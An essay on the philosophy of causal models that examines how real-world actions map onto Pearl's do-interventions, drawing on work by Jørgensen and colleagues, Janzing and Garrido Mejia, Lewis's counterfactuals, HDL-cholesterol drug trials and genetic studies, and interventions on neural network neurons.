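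Merging variables is sometimes the better choice. Suppose two taps fill a bath, and the water level depends on their total flow plus some noise. Someone can fix the flow of either tap or both. A model with a variable for each tap fails, because fixing both taps counts as fixing the first, and the model predicts that the second will keep varying. A model with only the total flow and the water level passes. Merging works here because only the total matters, whereas heart disease depends on which kind of cholesterol makes up the total.

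### Tailored actions and a reversed arrow

Because the target interpretation judges a model by whatever actions happen to be available, a peculiar set of actions can make it endorse the wrong arrow. Jørgensen and colleagues give an example with two yes-or-no variables, which we can picture as lamps. Lamp 1 is on half the time. A wire runs from it to lamp 2, which is on 60% of the time when lamp 1 is on and 40% of the time when lamp 1 is off. The only ways to interfere are four buttons, and somebody has designed each of them to act on both lamps:

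| Button | Lamp 1 is on | Lamp 2 is on |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% of the time | always |
| B | 40% of the time | never |
| C | always | 50% of the time |
| D | never | 50% of the time |

Pressing button A counts as switching on lamp 2. According to the model that matches the wiring, this should not affect lamp 1, which should still be on half the time. But lamp 1 is on 60% of the time, so the model fails.

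The reversed model, with an arrow from lamp 2 to lamp 1, fits the undisturbed data equally well. It predicts that lamp 1 will be on 60% of the time if lamp 2 is always on, and that fixing lamp 1 will leave lamp 2 on half the time. These predictions are right for all four buttons. The reversed model is valid under the target interpretation, whichever interventions are on the list.

An electrician who opened the box would say that the reversed model's arrow is wrong, but someone who can only press the buttons will never be misled by it. The disagreement would matter in practice if a fifth button switched on lamp 2 without affecting lamp 1. The reversed model would then fail, and the original model would still fail because of button A. If we count only perfect interventions, both models pass with the four existing buttons.

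The example depends on the designer matching each change in one lamp to the change in the other. Jørgensen and colleagues mention earlier suggestions that the absence of such fine-tuning may be a fundamental property of causal models. The target interpretation cannot express this property, because it treats a carefully tailored button like any other.

Giving up one of the remaining properties instead is no better. If an action can count as an intervention even though its distribution does not factorise along the graph, then only models with a missing arrow can fail. The clinic's graphs link every pair of variables, so both would pass. If classifications can depend on which other interventions are on the list, models can fail, but arbitrarily. Jørgensen and colleagues construct such an interpretation for two independent variables and an action that sets both to 0. If the list contains only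 "set the first to 0", the action counts as that intervention and the model fails. If "set both to 0" is added, the action counts as that instead and the model passes. They use this interpretation only to complete the proof that each property is separate, and do not expect it to be useful.

### Counting only the simplest action

The target interpretation goes wrong when it counts as interventions elaborate actions that no one would regard as a fair way to change the target. Jørgensen and colleagues illustrate this with a sedentary person who wonders how smoking a pack of cigarettes over a week's holiday would affect their heart. Leaving ethics aside, a researcher could pay similar people to smoke a pack in a week and measure their hearts before and after. But if the participants also started exercising rigorously to offset the damage, the measurements would not answer the question.

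Participants can't smoke and keep everything else the same, because smokers take smoking breaks and carry lighters. Such a rule would also be undesirable, because their hearts would have to stay the same too. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that smoking and exercising doesn't qualify because it isn't the simplest change to a person's routine that includes smoking a pack.

They turn this into an interpretation by giving each action a number for its complexity. For each intervention, they keep only the least complex of the actions that count as that intervention under the target interpretation, much as Lewis's theory keeps only the closest worlds. Every model that passes the target interpretation also passes this one, but not the other way round.

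Under this interpretation, an action that behaves exactly like an intervention doesn't count as that intervention if there is a simpler way to do the same thing. For example, if setting B to 5 is simpler than setting B to 5 and also replacing the source of A with a random number generator, the second action no longer counts, even though the data look the same. One action can still count as several different interventions if it is the simplest way to carry out each of them.

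In the clinic, posting the pills is presumably simpler than sending nurses to every patient. If so, only posting counts as do(X = 1), so the colleague's prediction of 60% is right and the other doctor's 72% is wrong. But if the clinic has nurses with time to spare and no list of addresses, sending nurses may be simpler, in which case the other doctor's model passes and the colleague's fails.

A small game shows how much the choice of complexity measure matters. A player chooses one of six positions at random. Positions 1, 2 and 3 are on the left, and 4, 5 and 6 are on the right. The player wins at 1, 3 and 5 and loses at the others. An observer who records only the side and the result will find that players win two thirds of the time on the left and one third on the right. The observer's model has an arrow from side to result and predicts a 2/3 chance of winning for do(side = left).

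On the target interpretation, always choosing position 1 and always choosing position 2 both count as going left. The first always wins and the second always loses, so the model fails.

Less specific actions could instead count as simpler. Jørgensen and colleagues measure how unspecific an action is by its entropy, which is higher the more evenly the choice is spread over the options, and define complexity as 1 divided by the entropy. Always choosing the same position has zero entropy, so its complexity is infinite. Choosing between two positions with equal probability has an entropy of 1 bit and a complexity of 1. Choosing among the three positions on the left with equal probability has an entropy of about 1.58 bits and a complexity of about 0.63, the lowest possible for going left. A player who does this wins two thirds of the time, so the model passes.

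Now suppose that complexity is the number of steps the player has to take. Positions 2 and 5 are two steps away, and the others are three. The simplest way to go left is to walk to position 2 every time and lose, so the model fails. The simplest way to go right is to walk to position 5, which always wins, so the model fails there too.

Both measures are sensible for some purpose. The forecast of 2/3 is good for a crowd of strangers who hear only "go left" and spread out, but bad for a robot built to save energy. The model contains only the side and the result, so it doesn't determine which measure to use.

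The measure of an action's complexity must come from outside the model. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that, under some technical conditions, a model that can reproduce all the data will pass if an action's complexity is measured by how many of the model's rules it changes. But the nurses' visits change a different number of rules in each of the two doctors' models, so this number cannot be the measure.

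Whether the total cholesterol model fails also depends on how complexity is defined. If a treatment is simpler when it changes only one kind of cholesterol, the simplest ways to raise mean TC by 1 are to raise LDL alone or HDL alone, and the model is wrong about both. If complexity is instead the sum of the squares of the two changes, raising each by 0.5 has a complexity of 0.5, compared with 1 for raising either alone. Raising both equally is then the simplest treatment, and the model's prediction of 0.5 is correct.

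### Starting from elementary actions

A related proposal uses simplicity to define the direction of causation itself. In *A phenomenological account for causality in terms of elementary actions*, Janzing and Garrido Mejia (2024) start with a set of actions that they call elementary. For two variables, X causes Y relative to that set if every action in it changes either the distribution of X or the probabilities of Y given X, but not both.

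In their first example, a child puts a ball on a sloping track, and two light barriers measure its speed at the bottom. An older child tends to start the ball higher up, which changes the distribution of starting positions but not how speed depends on position. Moving the light barriers further along, where the ball has slowed down, does the opposite. To change the distribution of speeds without changing the probability of each position given the speed, somebody would have to change both the child's behaviour and the barriers in precisely matched ways. So position causes speed, as expected.

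The definition also implies a causal direction in cases where people have no firm expectations about one. Suppose somebody has a current account and a savings account, and the elementary actions are to pay money into or out of the current account and to transfer money between the two. A transfer changes both balances, while a payment changes only the current balance, so the definition implies that the savings balance causes the current balance.

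A transfer affects both accounts equally, and it counts as an intervention on savings only because wages and bills go through the other account. If they went through savings instead, the arrow would point the other way. Janzing and Garrido Mejia admit that this dependence on other actions may seem worrying, but they see no way to avoid it when nobody can trace how the variables are connected.

The causal direction can also change with circumstances. If rabbits in a hutch have plenty of food, adding a rabbit raises the total they eat but not the amount per rabbit, while giving them an appetiser raises both, so the amount per rabbit causes the total. If food is short, adding a rabbit lowers the amount per rabbit but does not change the total, while supplying more food raises both, so the total causes the amount per rabbit.

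In a version of the cholesterol problem that uses averages, even the direction of the arrow is ambiguous. Suppose X₁ determines Y₁, and Y₂ determines X₂, but people discuss only the average of the two Xs and the average of the two Ys. Somebody who can change X₁ and Y₁ finds that changing X₁ moves both averages while changing Y₁ moves only the Y average, and concludes that X causes Y. Somebody who can change X₂ and Y₂ concludes the reverse, and both are right about the effects of their own actions.

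For more than two variables, Janzing and Garrido Mejia require each elementary action to change exactly one variable's rule given its parents. They also require each variable to have at least one action that changes its rule. Jørgensen and colleagues consider this similar to the target interpretation, because under both, an action that changes several rules can make a graph invalid. They raise two objections.

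This definition requires an action on every variable. Suppose the clinic can only change who takes the drug, and the share of exercisers and the recovery rates for each kind of patient stay the same whatever it does. The colleague's graph is then invalid under this definition, because nothing the clinic does changes the rules for exercise and recovery. The colleague's model still predicts every result correctly, because those rules are stable. Jørgensen and colleagues count such a model as valid under any interpretation that requires the targets to follow their new rules.

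The demand serves a purpose in the bank example. If transfers were the only possible action, nothing would distinguish the two accounts, so the definition would have no basis for choosing a direction. But in the clinic, changes in who takes the drug are already informative, because they leave exercise alone. Janzing and Garrido Mejia themselves prove that, under mild conditions, changing the distribution of X while keeping the probabilities of Y given X must change both the distribution of Y and the probabilities of X given Y. So such an action cannot fit the reversed arrow.

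The other objection is that the data do not always determine whether an action has changed a rule. Suppose nobody takes a new drug, and 40% of patients recover. The clinic then gives it to everyone, and 60% recover. To decide whether the clinic changed only who takes the drug, we need to compare the recovery rate among treated patients before and after, but nobody was treated before. Jørgensen and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing the result with a fully specified model. If the model's rule gives treated patients a 60% recovery rate, the trial fits that rule, whether or not anyone had taken the drug before. This solution seems right, but it means we can no longer use the definition to derive the graph from actions and data alone.

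Janzing and Garrido Mejia leave open where the notion of an elementary action comes from. In an appendix they point to quantum computing, where physicists treat an operation as elementary if they can describe a physical interaction that carries it out. A shop has no comparable test for its advertising campaigns. In another example, a campaign for laptops changes how many people decide to buy one, but not how likely a laptop buyer is to want a laptop rucksack. A campaign for the rucksacks changes that likelihood but not the number of people who decide to buy a laptop, so the decision to buy a laptop causes the decision to buy the rucksack. A campaign that offers the two together at a low price may change both. Janzing and Garrido Mejia don't include it among the elementary actions because the separate campaigns seem more natural, though they admit this is debatable. If the shop counts the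 joint offer as elementary, the arrow from laptop to rucksack is no longer valid.

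## Does a causal model need a stated link to actions?

The shop has to decide whether a joint offer counts as an elementary action, because its graph of laptops and rucksacks doesn't contain the answer. Someone who follows Pearl might say that this decision concerns how to apply the model and doesn't affect what do(x) means. Jørgensen and colleagues argue that a model makes no definite prediction about the world until somebody has made such decisions. Their argument turns on how to understand a single sentence. Sofia, who thinks that A causes B, predicts:

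*If you set B to 5, A will still have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.*

If she is right about the arrow, this should be true. Jørgensen and colleagues look for an account of "if" on which it is.

### Three ways to read Sofia's prediction

Mathematicians usually treat "if p, then q" as false only when p is true and q is false, a reading logicians call the material conditional. On this reading, Sofia's prediction is far too easy to satisfy, because it is true whenever nobody sets B to 5. "If you set B to 6, B will always be 5" is also true on any day when nobody sets B to 6, though it should be false whatever anyone does. The material conditional also makes at least one of "if p, then q" and "if q, then p" true for any two statements p and q. But "if you set B to 6, it will always be 5" and "if B is always 5, you set it to 6" should both be false.

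A strict conditional covers every case in some range. If the range is the set of available actions, Sofia's prediction means that A has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 after every available action that makes B always 5. This is too hard to satisfy, because her opponent found an action that made B equal 5 and A equal 1, so the prediction is false even if A does cause B.

The strict reading also goes wrong when we add a condition. Any action that fixes A at 0 and B at 5 also fixes B at 5, so if Sofia's prediction is true on this reading, so is the absurd sentence "if you set A to 0 and B to 5, A will still have a variance of 1". If some available action fixes both variables, the absurd sentence is false on the strict reading, and so is Sofia's prediction. If no available action does, the absurd sentence is true by default, which is the same fault as in the material conditional.

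Sofia could add a condition of her own: "If you set B to 5 *and leave the distribution of A alone*, A will still have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1." Her claim would then have the circular interpretation. No action could refute it, but it would be just as true if B caused A, because the if-clause already contains the result.

The remaining reading is the one Stalnaker and Lewis developed for sentences like those about Otto's party. On this reading, Sofia's prediction is true if A keeps its mean and variance in the closest cases where B is always 5. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that the closest cases could be those that result from the simplest actions. Suppose that A causes B and that three actions are available, though nobody takes any of them: fixing B at 5, fixing B at 6, and fixing A at 0 together with B at 5. Suppose also that fixing two variables is more complicated than fixing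 one.

| Sentence | Right answer | Material | Strict | Closest case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If you set B to 5, A will still have a variance of 1 | True | True | False | True |
| If you set B to 6, B will always be 5 | False | True | False | False |
| If you set A to 0 and B to 5, A will still have a variance of 1 | False | True | False | False |

Only the closest-case reading gets all three right. The strict reading corresponds to the target interpretation, which counts every action that gives the target variables their new rules, and the closest-case reading to the interpretation that counts only the simplest of those actions.

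Philosophers including Kai von Fintel and Timothy Williamson have questioned whether Lewis's examples rule out strict conditionals. A defender of the strict reading could say that Sofia's prediction covers only the actions people are taking seriously when she makes it, and that nobody considers fixing A until someone mentions it. But someone must then specify which actions those are, and that choice serves much the same purpose as a ranking.

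### Is the ranking an afterthought?

We need a ranking because we can't require everything except B to stay the same. Lewis explained why with the example of kangaroos without tails. If the tracks they leave in the sand are the same as now, something other than a tail must be making them. If their genes are the same, genes must control growth differently. Keeping one thing the same means changing another, so we have to decide which similarities matter more.

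Pearl wrote that similarities can be read into the do-operator "as an afterthought". Jørgensen and colleagues reply that if we base our interpretation on the simplest action, we need the ranking that determines which action is simplest before we can make any prediction, so the ranking is basic. They add that using do(x) both for operations in a model and for actions in the world "risks obfuscating these fundamental issues, rather than solving them".

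When they quote Pearl's passage, they insert "[including interventional claims]" after "counterfactuals". The insertion is consistent with Pearl's use of the word, although the passage compares his theory with Lewis's account of sentences such as "if Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a war". In his 2013 paper, Pearl writes the probability that an outcome would occur "had action do(X = x) been performed" as P(Yₓ = y). He calls such expressions prospective counterfactuals, whereas the sentence about Oswald and Kennedy is a retrospective one. Pearl therefore treats predictions about interventions as a kind of counterfactual.

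But Pearl's remark is about working out what a model implies. To get the answer for do(B = 5) in Sofia's model, we replace one equation and solve the rest, without comparing any worlds. Jørgensen and colleagues are asking when an action by her opponent makes the if-clause true. Pearl can be right about the calculation even if they are right about this. He goes beyond the calculation when he writes that counterfactuals rest directly on the mechanisms that govern the worlds in question. That claim helps with the opponent's experiment only if somebody already knows which mechanisms the experiment replaced.

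Markus (2021), in *Causal effects and counterfactual conditionals*, finds that Pearl's arguments support only a weak equivalence between his theory and Lewis's. We can express Pearl's theory in Lewis's notation, but the two theories differ too fundamentally for a stronger equivalence. So even if we can interpret the do-operator in terms of similarity between possible worlds, that doesn't show that the two theories answer the same questions.

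Still, the argument of Jørgensen and colleagues doesn't prove that every user of causal models needs a ranking, because their interpretation that counts only perfect interventions has none. Under that interpretation, an action counts as do(B = 5) in Sofia's graph only if A, which has no parents, keeps its old distribution, so her prediction is true by definition. If we reverse the arrow, no action counts as do(B = 5), because A can't depend on B when B never varies. Neither model can therefore be wrong about do(B = 5), just as under the circular interpretation. Sofia's model can still fail when an action changes the distribution of A and B still depends on A, because B may respond differently from what she predicts.

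Sofia could do better by naming the action. She could say that turning a certain dial to 5, and nothing else, is do(B = 5). This needs no ranking of actions, and her prediction is false if turning the dial changes the distribution of A. So the argument shows that she needs some link between actions and interventions before she makes the prediction, and a ranking is one way to provide it.

### Letting the model measure the distance

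Pearl concludes in his 2013 paper that people probably "share a similarity measure" for comparing possibilities, since they understand one another's counterfactuals, and that the mind must store it in a compact form. He thinks that form is a structural model. If so, the model might already contain the ranking that Jørgensen and colleagues ask for.

Galles and Pearl wrote in 1997 that local interventions give a metric for deciding which worlds are closest. In 1998 they defined the distance between two worlds as the smallest number of local interventions that turns one into the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* describes two formal constraints that Lewis places on similarity. Any two worlds must be rankable by their closeness to the actual world, with ties allowed, and no world may be closer to the actual world than the actual world itself.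 Counting interventions meets both constraints, which is enough for comparing the logic of structural models with Lewis's logic.

Choosing the action that changes fewer rules isn't enough to decide whether an experiment supports Sofia. An action that sets B to 5 and leaves A as it was changes one rule in Sofia's model but two in the model where B causes A. An action that sets B to 5 and gives A a mean of 2.5 and a variance of 0.5 changes two rules in Sofia's model but one in the other. So if both actions are available, each side finds that the action that changes fewer rules in its own model confirms its own arrow.

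This happens with any pair of models that fit the same undisturbed data. Setting B to 5 always changes at least the rule for B. If some action changes only that rule, it changes the fewest rules possible, and the closest case agrees with the model.

Jørgensen and colleagues say that using the model's own distances amounts to using the circular interpretation. This is slightly too strong if we compare only actions that people can take. Suppose the only way to make B equal 5 also fixes A at 1. That action is then the closest case because it is the only one, and both models are wrong about it. But Galles and Pearl's distance applies to all the worlds a model can describe, whether or not anyone can bring them about. Those worlds always include one where only the rule for B has changed, so the charge of circularity is correct for their version.

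### One notation for two things

Jørgensen and colleagues think people overlook these problems partly because of the notation. The claim that do(B = 5) leaves A unchanged is a theorem about an edit to Sofia's model, but it may be false of something her opponent does in the laboratory. If do(B = 5) stands for both the edit and the opponent's action, the claim looks like a theorem in both cases.

As an example of this conflation, they quote Galles and Pearl, who "define the action do(X = x) as the minimal change in M", where M is the causal model. An action would then be a change to a set of equations. But in *Axioms of causal relevance*, where the same words appear, the sentence begins with the condition that we interpret each function in the model as "an independent physical mechanism". So Galles and Pearl do state a link between the equations and mechanisms in the world. They don't say which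 human actions change only one mechanism, and that is what the clinic's doctors disagree about.

Some counterfactuals, such as "if I were young", describe something that no action could bring about. In a note in the same paper, Galles and Pearl invite readers troubled by this to replace "action" with "modification". The definitions and proofs work just as well with either word, which suggests that "action" was only a convenient name for an edit to the model. But they also advertise their scheme as a way to predict the effects of a huge number of combinations of actions. If "action" meant only a modification of the model, nobody planning to do anything would care about these predictions. Galles and Pearl therefore need "action" to mean both an edit to the model and something a person can do in the world.

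Jørgensen and colleagues have clearer evidence in a 2016 textbook by Pearl, Madelyn Glymour and Nicholas Jewell, which says that when we "intervene on a variable in a model", we "change the system". Editing a model of the clinic doesn't change the clinic, as the three surely know. The loose wording doesn't affect the mathematics, but it can do harm when someone answers a doubt about an experiment with a theorem about a model. Pearl did this when he replied to worries about different ways of losing weight by proving that consistency holds in every structural model.

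In a talk about causality and counterfactuals, the logician Baltag (2023) called the relationship between interventions and the conditionals of Lewis and Stalnaker "murky" and said that even Galles and Pearl's work suffers from this. His complaint is about the logic rather than the link to actions.

### What Pearl's side can answer

Nobody seems to have published a reply to Jørgensen and colleagues in 2025 or 2026, but Pearl's earlier writing and the philosophy of science suggest several answers.

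People usually know something about the mechanisms before they test a model. The philosopher Tim Maudlin argues that if we know the laws of nature, we can know what caused an event without first knowing any counterfactuals. Suppose a world obeys Newton's laws and its forces act only at very short range. If a particle at rest starts to move just as another particle hits it, we can tell that the collision caused the movement, even if we don't know what would have happened without the collision.

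Time order can provide similar knowledge. Suppose A is a reading taken on Monday and B is one taken on Tuesday. Sofia's opponent does something on Tuesday that makes B equal 5, but A was already stuck at 1 on Monday. Because Tuesday's action can't have affected Monday's reading, Sofia can say that something else must have affected A, without relying on her model's prediction. Time order also rules out B as a cause of A.

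We can use time order to choose an arrow's direction only if we know when each reading was taken. Jørgensen and colleagues cite recent work showing that a causal graph doesn't determine which points in time its variables refer to. In the clinic, "exercises regularly" might describe the month before a patient starts taking the drug or the month after. If it covers both, we can't use time order to decide which way the arrow between exercise and the drug should point.

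Physical contact is another source of evidence. An engineer who grounds one wire in a circuit can see that the clip isn't touching any others. But contact is less helpful when a variable summarises several things. In the simplified cholesterol example, treatments act on LDL, HDL or both, never directly on the total, and researchers who record only the total can't tell which of these a treatment changed.

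We could try to solve this by describing the system in more detail, so that an action counts as an intervention on total cholesterol if it counts as a suitable intervention on LDL and HDL in a finer model. Research on causal abstraction, which studies when one causal model is a simplified version of another, usually links the two models' interventions in this way. But Jørgensen and colleagues point out that we would then have to decide which actions count as interventions on LDL and HDL, presumably by using a still finer model, and so on. The regress ends only if there is no doubt at some level about what counts as an intervention, as with the units of an artificial neural network.

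Earlier experiments can help as well, but somebody had to decide which interventions those experiments were.

Jørgensen and colleagues accept much of this answer. They write that successful science often seems to rely on implicit restrictions on which actions count, and that background knowledge and experimental protocols may enforce these restrictions. But the answer also supports their main point. The laws, the dates and the engineer's clip aren't in the causal graph, so a scientist who relies on them is using an unstated link between actions and interventions.

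Pearl's side could also say that every scientific theory needs assumptions to connect it to the world. Newton's second law relates force, mass and acceleration, but it doesn't specify which forces act on a falling apple. If physicists defined the force on a body as whatever accounts for its acceleration, the law could never fail, just as Sofia's model can't fail under the circular interpretation. They avoid this by using separate laws for gravity, springs and so on, which predict the force before anyone measures the acceleration. In *Causal Content and Global Laws*, Ismael argues that philosophers focus too much on the finished products of science and should pay more attention to the experimental side of modelling, which deals with parts of the world that are open to outside influence. On this view, we shouldn't expect a network to contain everything that experimenters know about acting on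 a system.

The comparison is good, but physicists do write down the law of gravity, and they would not claim to have predicted how an apple falls without it. The equivalent for the clinic would be to state before the trial that nurses who bring pills also get patients to exercise.

Causal models also require more to be specified than many other models do. To forecast recovery from the clinic's records, someone has to decide how to measure exercise and recovery, but doesn't have to say what people might do to the patients. For a causal model, they have to do both. Without the second, nothing that the arrows add to the records can be tested.

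The remaining defence is that an exact calculus is useful even if nobody has decided how to apply it. Mathematicians have worked out which graphs a given set of interventions can tell apart, which helps researchers choose experiments. The clinic's doctors can calculate that one model predicts 60% for do(X = 1) and the other 72%, so they know before any trial that there is a difference to test. Jørgensen and colleagues rely on the same mathematics, but they argue that these results assume we know which intervention each experiment carried out.

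Even when the assumption is true, the results may not apply to the next action. In another of their examples, researchers want to learn about two hidden quantities, C and D, from measurements that mix them. Each has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.5. One experiment raises the mean of C by 1, which raises the mean of D by 0.5. Another gives D a mean of 1 and makes it independent of C. The researchers correctly assume that each experiment was a perfect intervention on a single quantity. An existing theorem then lets them recover the model, including its arrow from C to D, except for the names and scales of the variables.

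Now somebody takes a third action, which raises the means of both C and D by 1. Under both the target interpretation and the one that counts only perfect interventions, this action counts as the intervention that raises C alone. The model therefore predicts that the mean of D will rise by 0.5, but it rises by 1. The theorem is correct, and so was the researchers' assumption about their experiments, but they also needed an assumption about all the other actions that people might take.

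### What would settle the dispute

Suppose two researchers both accept the colleague's model of the clinic, with the same arrows and the same probabilities. One counts posting the pills as do(X = 1), and the other counts having nurses bring them. Both calculate a recovery rate of 60%, but the first expects it when the pills come by post, and the second when nurses bring them. If a causal model is a mathematical object, they have the same model and the link to actions is separate from it, but if a causal model is something that predicts the results of actions, they have different models.

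Galles and Pearl describe a causal model as a mathematical object that provides an answer to "every causal query about the domain". The clinic's manager wants to know what will happen if nurses bring the pills. This is a causal query about the clinic, but the model provides an answer only after somebody translates it into do-notation. So by Galles and Pearl's standard, either the link to actions is part of the model or the model is incomplete without it. They could avoid this conclusion by restricting the standard to queries that already contain do(x), but the manager would still need the translation.

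Evidence could settle parts of this dispute, though not how to use the phrase "causal model". Pearl's side would have a decisive answer if someone found a way to tell, from the model alone and before seeing the results, which intervention a new action corresponds to. The circularity theorem makes this unlikely, because two models that fit the same records can classify the same action differently.

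Jørgensen and colleagues use mostly invented examples, some deliberately artificial. Their case would be stronger if they could point to researchers who made wrong predictions, or argued for years, because nobody had stated the link. A direct test would be to describe planned experiments to specialists in a field and ask them, before anyone has the results, which interventions the experiments count as. If the specialists nearly always agreed, and their models then predicted the results, leaving the link unstated would do that field very little harm.

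## Is common understanding enough to decide which actions count?

For many experiments, specialists already agree on which actions count. Doctors who read a drug trial's protocol know what it means to give patients the drug or a placebo at random, and would agree on most of the ways to do it wrong. If specialists shared this kind of understanding of every variable in a causal model, researchers would not need to write down which actions correspond to which interventions.

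A 2017 textbook by Jonas Peters, Dominik Janzing and Bernhard Schölkopf relies on such an understanding. In their view, a randomised experiment can falsify a causal model that fits the undisturbed data perfectly. Jørgensen and colleagues quote the textbook's condition that "there is an agreement about what a randomized experiment should look like". Such an agreement would have ruled out Sofia's excuse, because she and her opponent would have settled on a way of setting B before either saw the result.

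Jørgensen and colleagues accept that intuition is sometimes good enough for useful causal modelling, but they doubt that people share a view of which actions carry out which interventions. Whether they do is partly a question of fact, which invented examples about lamps and bath taps cannot settle. Cardiology and the study of artificial neural networks offer better evidence, because cardiologists have long experience of randomised trials and neural network researchers control every part of the system they experiment on.

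### Drugs that raise HDL cholesterol

People with more HDL cholesterol in their blood have less heart disease, so HDL became known as "good" cholesterol. Schwartz, Olsson and colleagues (2012), in *Effects of Dalcetrapib in Patients with a Recent Acute Coronary Syndrome*, noted that it was still uncertain whether raising HDL by treatment would reduce the risk of heart disease. A model with an arrow from HDL to heart disease implies that do(HDL = high) would reduce it. Nobody can set HDL directly, but a drug can raise it by blocking CETP, a protein that moves cholesterol from HDL to LDL, the harmful kind.

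The ILLUMINATE trial tested one such drug, torcetrapib, in 15,067 patients at high risk. All took atorvastatin, which lowers LDL, and a randomly chosen group also took torcetrapib. The American College of Cardiology (ACC) gives the median follow-up as 550 days in *Investigation of Lipid Level Management to Understand its Impact in Atherosclerotic Events* (2010). After a year, according to *Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events*, HDL had risen by 72.1% in the torcetrapib group and LDL had fallen by 24.9%. Both changes should have helped, but major cardiovascular events happened at a 25% higher rate with torcetrapib (hazard ratio 1.25, 95% confidence interval 1.09 to 1.44), and deaths from any cause at a 58% higher rate (hazard ratio 1.58, 95% confidence interval 1.14 to 2.19).

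The torcetrapib result does not settle whether HDL protects the heart, because the drug also raised systolic blood pressure by 5.4 mm Hg, lowered potassium, and raised sodium, bicarbonate and aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body retain salt. Medical Xpress' *Major paper informs debate on use of good cholesterol raising drugs* (2007) gave two possible explanations for the harm that are consistent with HDL being protective. The extra aldosterone may have caused it, or blocking CETP may have left the HDL particles working less well. The investigators could not rule out either.

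Under both explanations, the trial was not an intervention on HDL alone, which is also what Sofia said about B. But the aldosterone explanation had evidence apart from the failed prediction. The investigators measured blood pressure and blood salts, and these measurements would have shown a side effect even if torcetrapib had prevented heart attacks. They also found a higher risk of death among patients on the drug whose potassium had fallen, or whose bicarbonate had risen, by more than the median amount, though they did this analysis after the trial.

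Some of the data suggested otherwise. In a 2007 commentary, the cardiologist Daniel Rader remarked that among patients on torcetrapib, those whose HDL rose more had fewer major cardiovascular events. We would expect this if HDL protected the heart while something else about the drug harmed it. But nobody had assigned patients to a large or a small rise. Those with a large rise may have been healthier to begin with, or better at taking their pills, so the comparison has the same weakness as the clinic's records.

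If aldosterone and blood pressure were to blame, a CETP blocker without those effects should show the benefit of HDL. Dalcetrapib was close to such a drug. In the dal-OUTCOMES trial, 15,871 patients who had recently had a heart attack or a similar emergency took either 600 mg a day or a placebo. HDL rose by 30%, according to SOLACI (2012), a Latin American society of cardiologists, and blood pressure was only 0.6 mm Hg higher than with the placebo. Over a median of 31 months, 8.3% of patients on dalcetrapib and 8% of those on the placebo had one of the events the trial counted, according to BioCentury's *Dalcetrapib*. The hazard ratio was 1.04, with a confidence interval from 0.93 to 1.16, which is consistent with at most a 7% reduction in the hazard.

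Even then, people could argue that the drug had done something else. The ACC's *A Study of Dalcetrapib in Patients Hospitalized for an Acute Coronary Syndrome* (2013) mentions the rise in blood pressure and in a marker of inflammation, and raises the possibility that all CETP blockers share such effects. This is a much weaker excuse for dalcetrapib than for torcetrapib, which raised blood pressure nine times as much. The same page suggests that the size and density of HDL particles may matter more than the level of HDL. This doesn't defend the original claim, because it replaces HDL level with a different variable.

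A successful trial would have been just as ambiguous. A third CETP blocker, anacetrapib, reduced coronary events in the REVEAL trial, but it lowered LDL as well as raising HDL, so the trial does not show that the rise in HDL caused the reduction.

### Genes as another way to change HDL

Genetic variants provide a further test. Parents pass them on more or less at random, so researchers can treat a variant that raises HDL as a kind of natural trial, a method called Mendelian randomisation. Benjamin Voight and colleagues published a large study of this kind in 2012, and *CANHEART*, an article on HDL as a risk factor, gives the main figures. About 2.6% of people carry a variant of the LIPG gene that raises HDL. Given the usual relationship between HDL and heart attacks, the variant should have multiplied the odds of one by 0.87. The observed figure was 0.99, with an interval from 0.88 to 1.11.

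The study also combined many variants into genetic scores. A rise of one standard deviation in HDL was associated with an odds ratio of 0.62 in observational data, but 0.93 (0.68 to 1.26) when the rise was due to genes. For LDL, the odds ratio was 1.54 in observational data and 2.13 with the genetic score. The method can therefore detect a harmful lipid, but the study found no clear sign that HDL is protective.

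But variants have side effects too. *HDL Is Not Dead Yet* reviews several that alter HDL, and many of the relevant places in the genome affect more than one lipid. Here are the results for those variants alongside LIPG and the two drugs that did not help:

| What changed HDL | HDL cholesterol | Heart disease |
|---|---|---|
| Torcetrapib | Up 72% | More events |
| Dalcetrapib | Up 30% | No clear difference |
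| LIPG variant | Higher | No clear difference |
| Rare ABCA1 variants | Lower | No increase |
| LCAT variant | Lower | No increase |
| Rare SCARB1 variant | Higher | More |
| Common CETP variants | Higher | Less |

If a higher HDL level protects the heart, most of these changes must also have done something else that happened to cancel the benefit. That could be true of any one of them, but it would be a strange coincidence if it were true of most of them. The CETP variants are the exception, but they may work through LDL, since CETP moves cholesterol between HDL and LDL. However, Burgess, Freitag and colleagues (2014), in *Using Multivariable Mendelian Randomization to Disentangle the Causal Effects of Lipid Fractions*, analysed 185 variants to separate the effects of HDL, LDL and triglycerides. They concluded that HDL may protect the heart after all.

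Cardiologists agreed about what the trials had done with the drugs. Nobody needed a theory of HDL to see that dalcetrapib didn't help these patients, and Roche stopped developing it. By Pearl's rule that a query should include the action's side effects, the trials measured the effects of do(torcetrapib) and do(dalcetrapib). But cardiologists couldn't tell from this shared understanding whether either drug carried out do(HDL = high). To judge that, they had to compare actions that raised HDL by different routes, which took years.

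Dividing total cholesterol into LDL and HDL solved the problem in the invented example, but in real patients HDL may itself need dividing. *Quo Vadis after AEGIS* describes genetic studies in which more cholesterol in medium-sized HDL particles is associated with less disease, while larger particles are associated with more.

### Neurons and concepts

Artificial neural networks look like the best case for common understanding, since a researcher who overwrites the value of one unit, or neuron, is literally carrying out Pearl's surgery. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) writes a small network, whose neurons are arranged in layers, as a structural causal model:

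H₁ = f₁(X), H₂ = f₂(H₁), Y = f₃(H₂)

Here X is the input, H₁ and H₂ are the hidden layers and Y is the output. For a given input, setting one neuron in H₂ to zero always has the same result.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) tests three popular methods of altering a network's activations, and all three put networks into states that differ from the ones they reach on their own. Researchers who agree on what they did to the neurons may therefore still disagree about what the results show about how the network normally works.

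A bigger difficulty is that people seldom want to know about single neurons. They want to know whether the network represents something they can name, such as whether two shapes match, and networks usually spread such information over many neurons. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) discusses a network that receives two pairs of objects and has to answer yes if both pairs match or both differ, and no otherwise. One might guess that it follows a simple algorithm that checks whether each pair matches and then compares the two answers.

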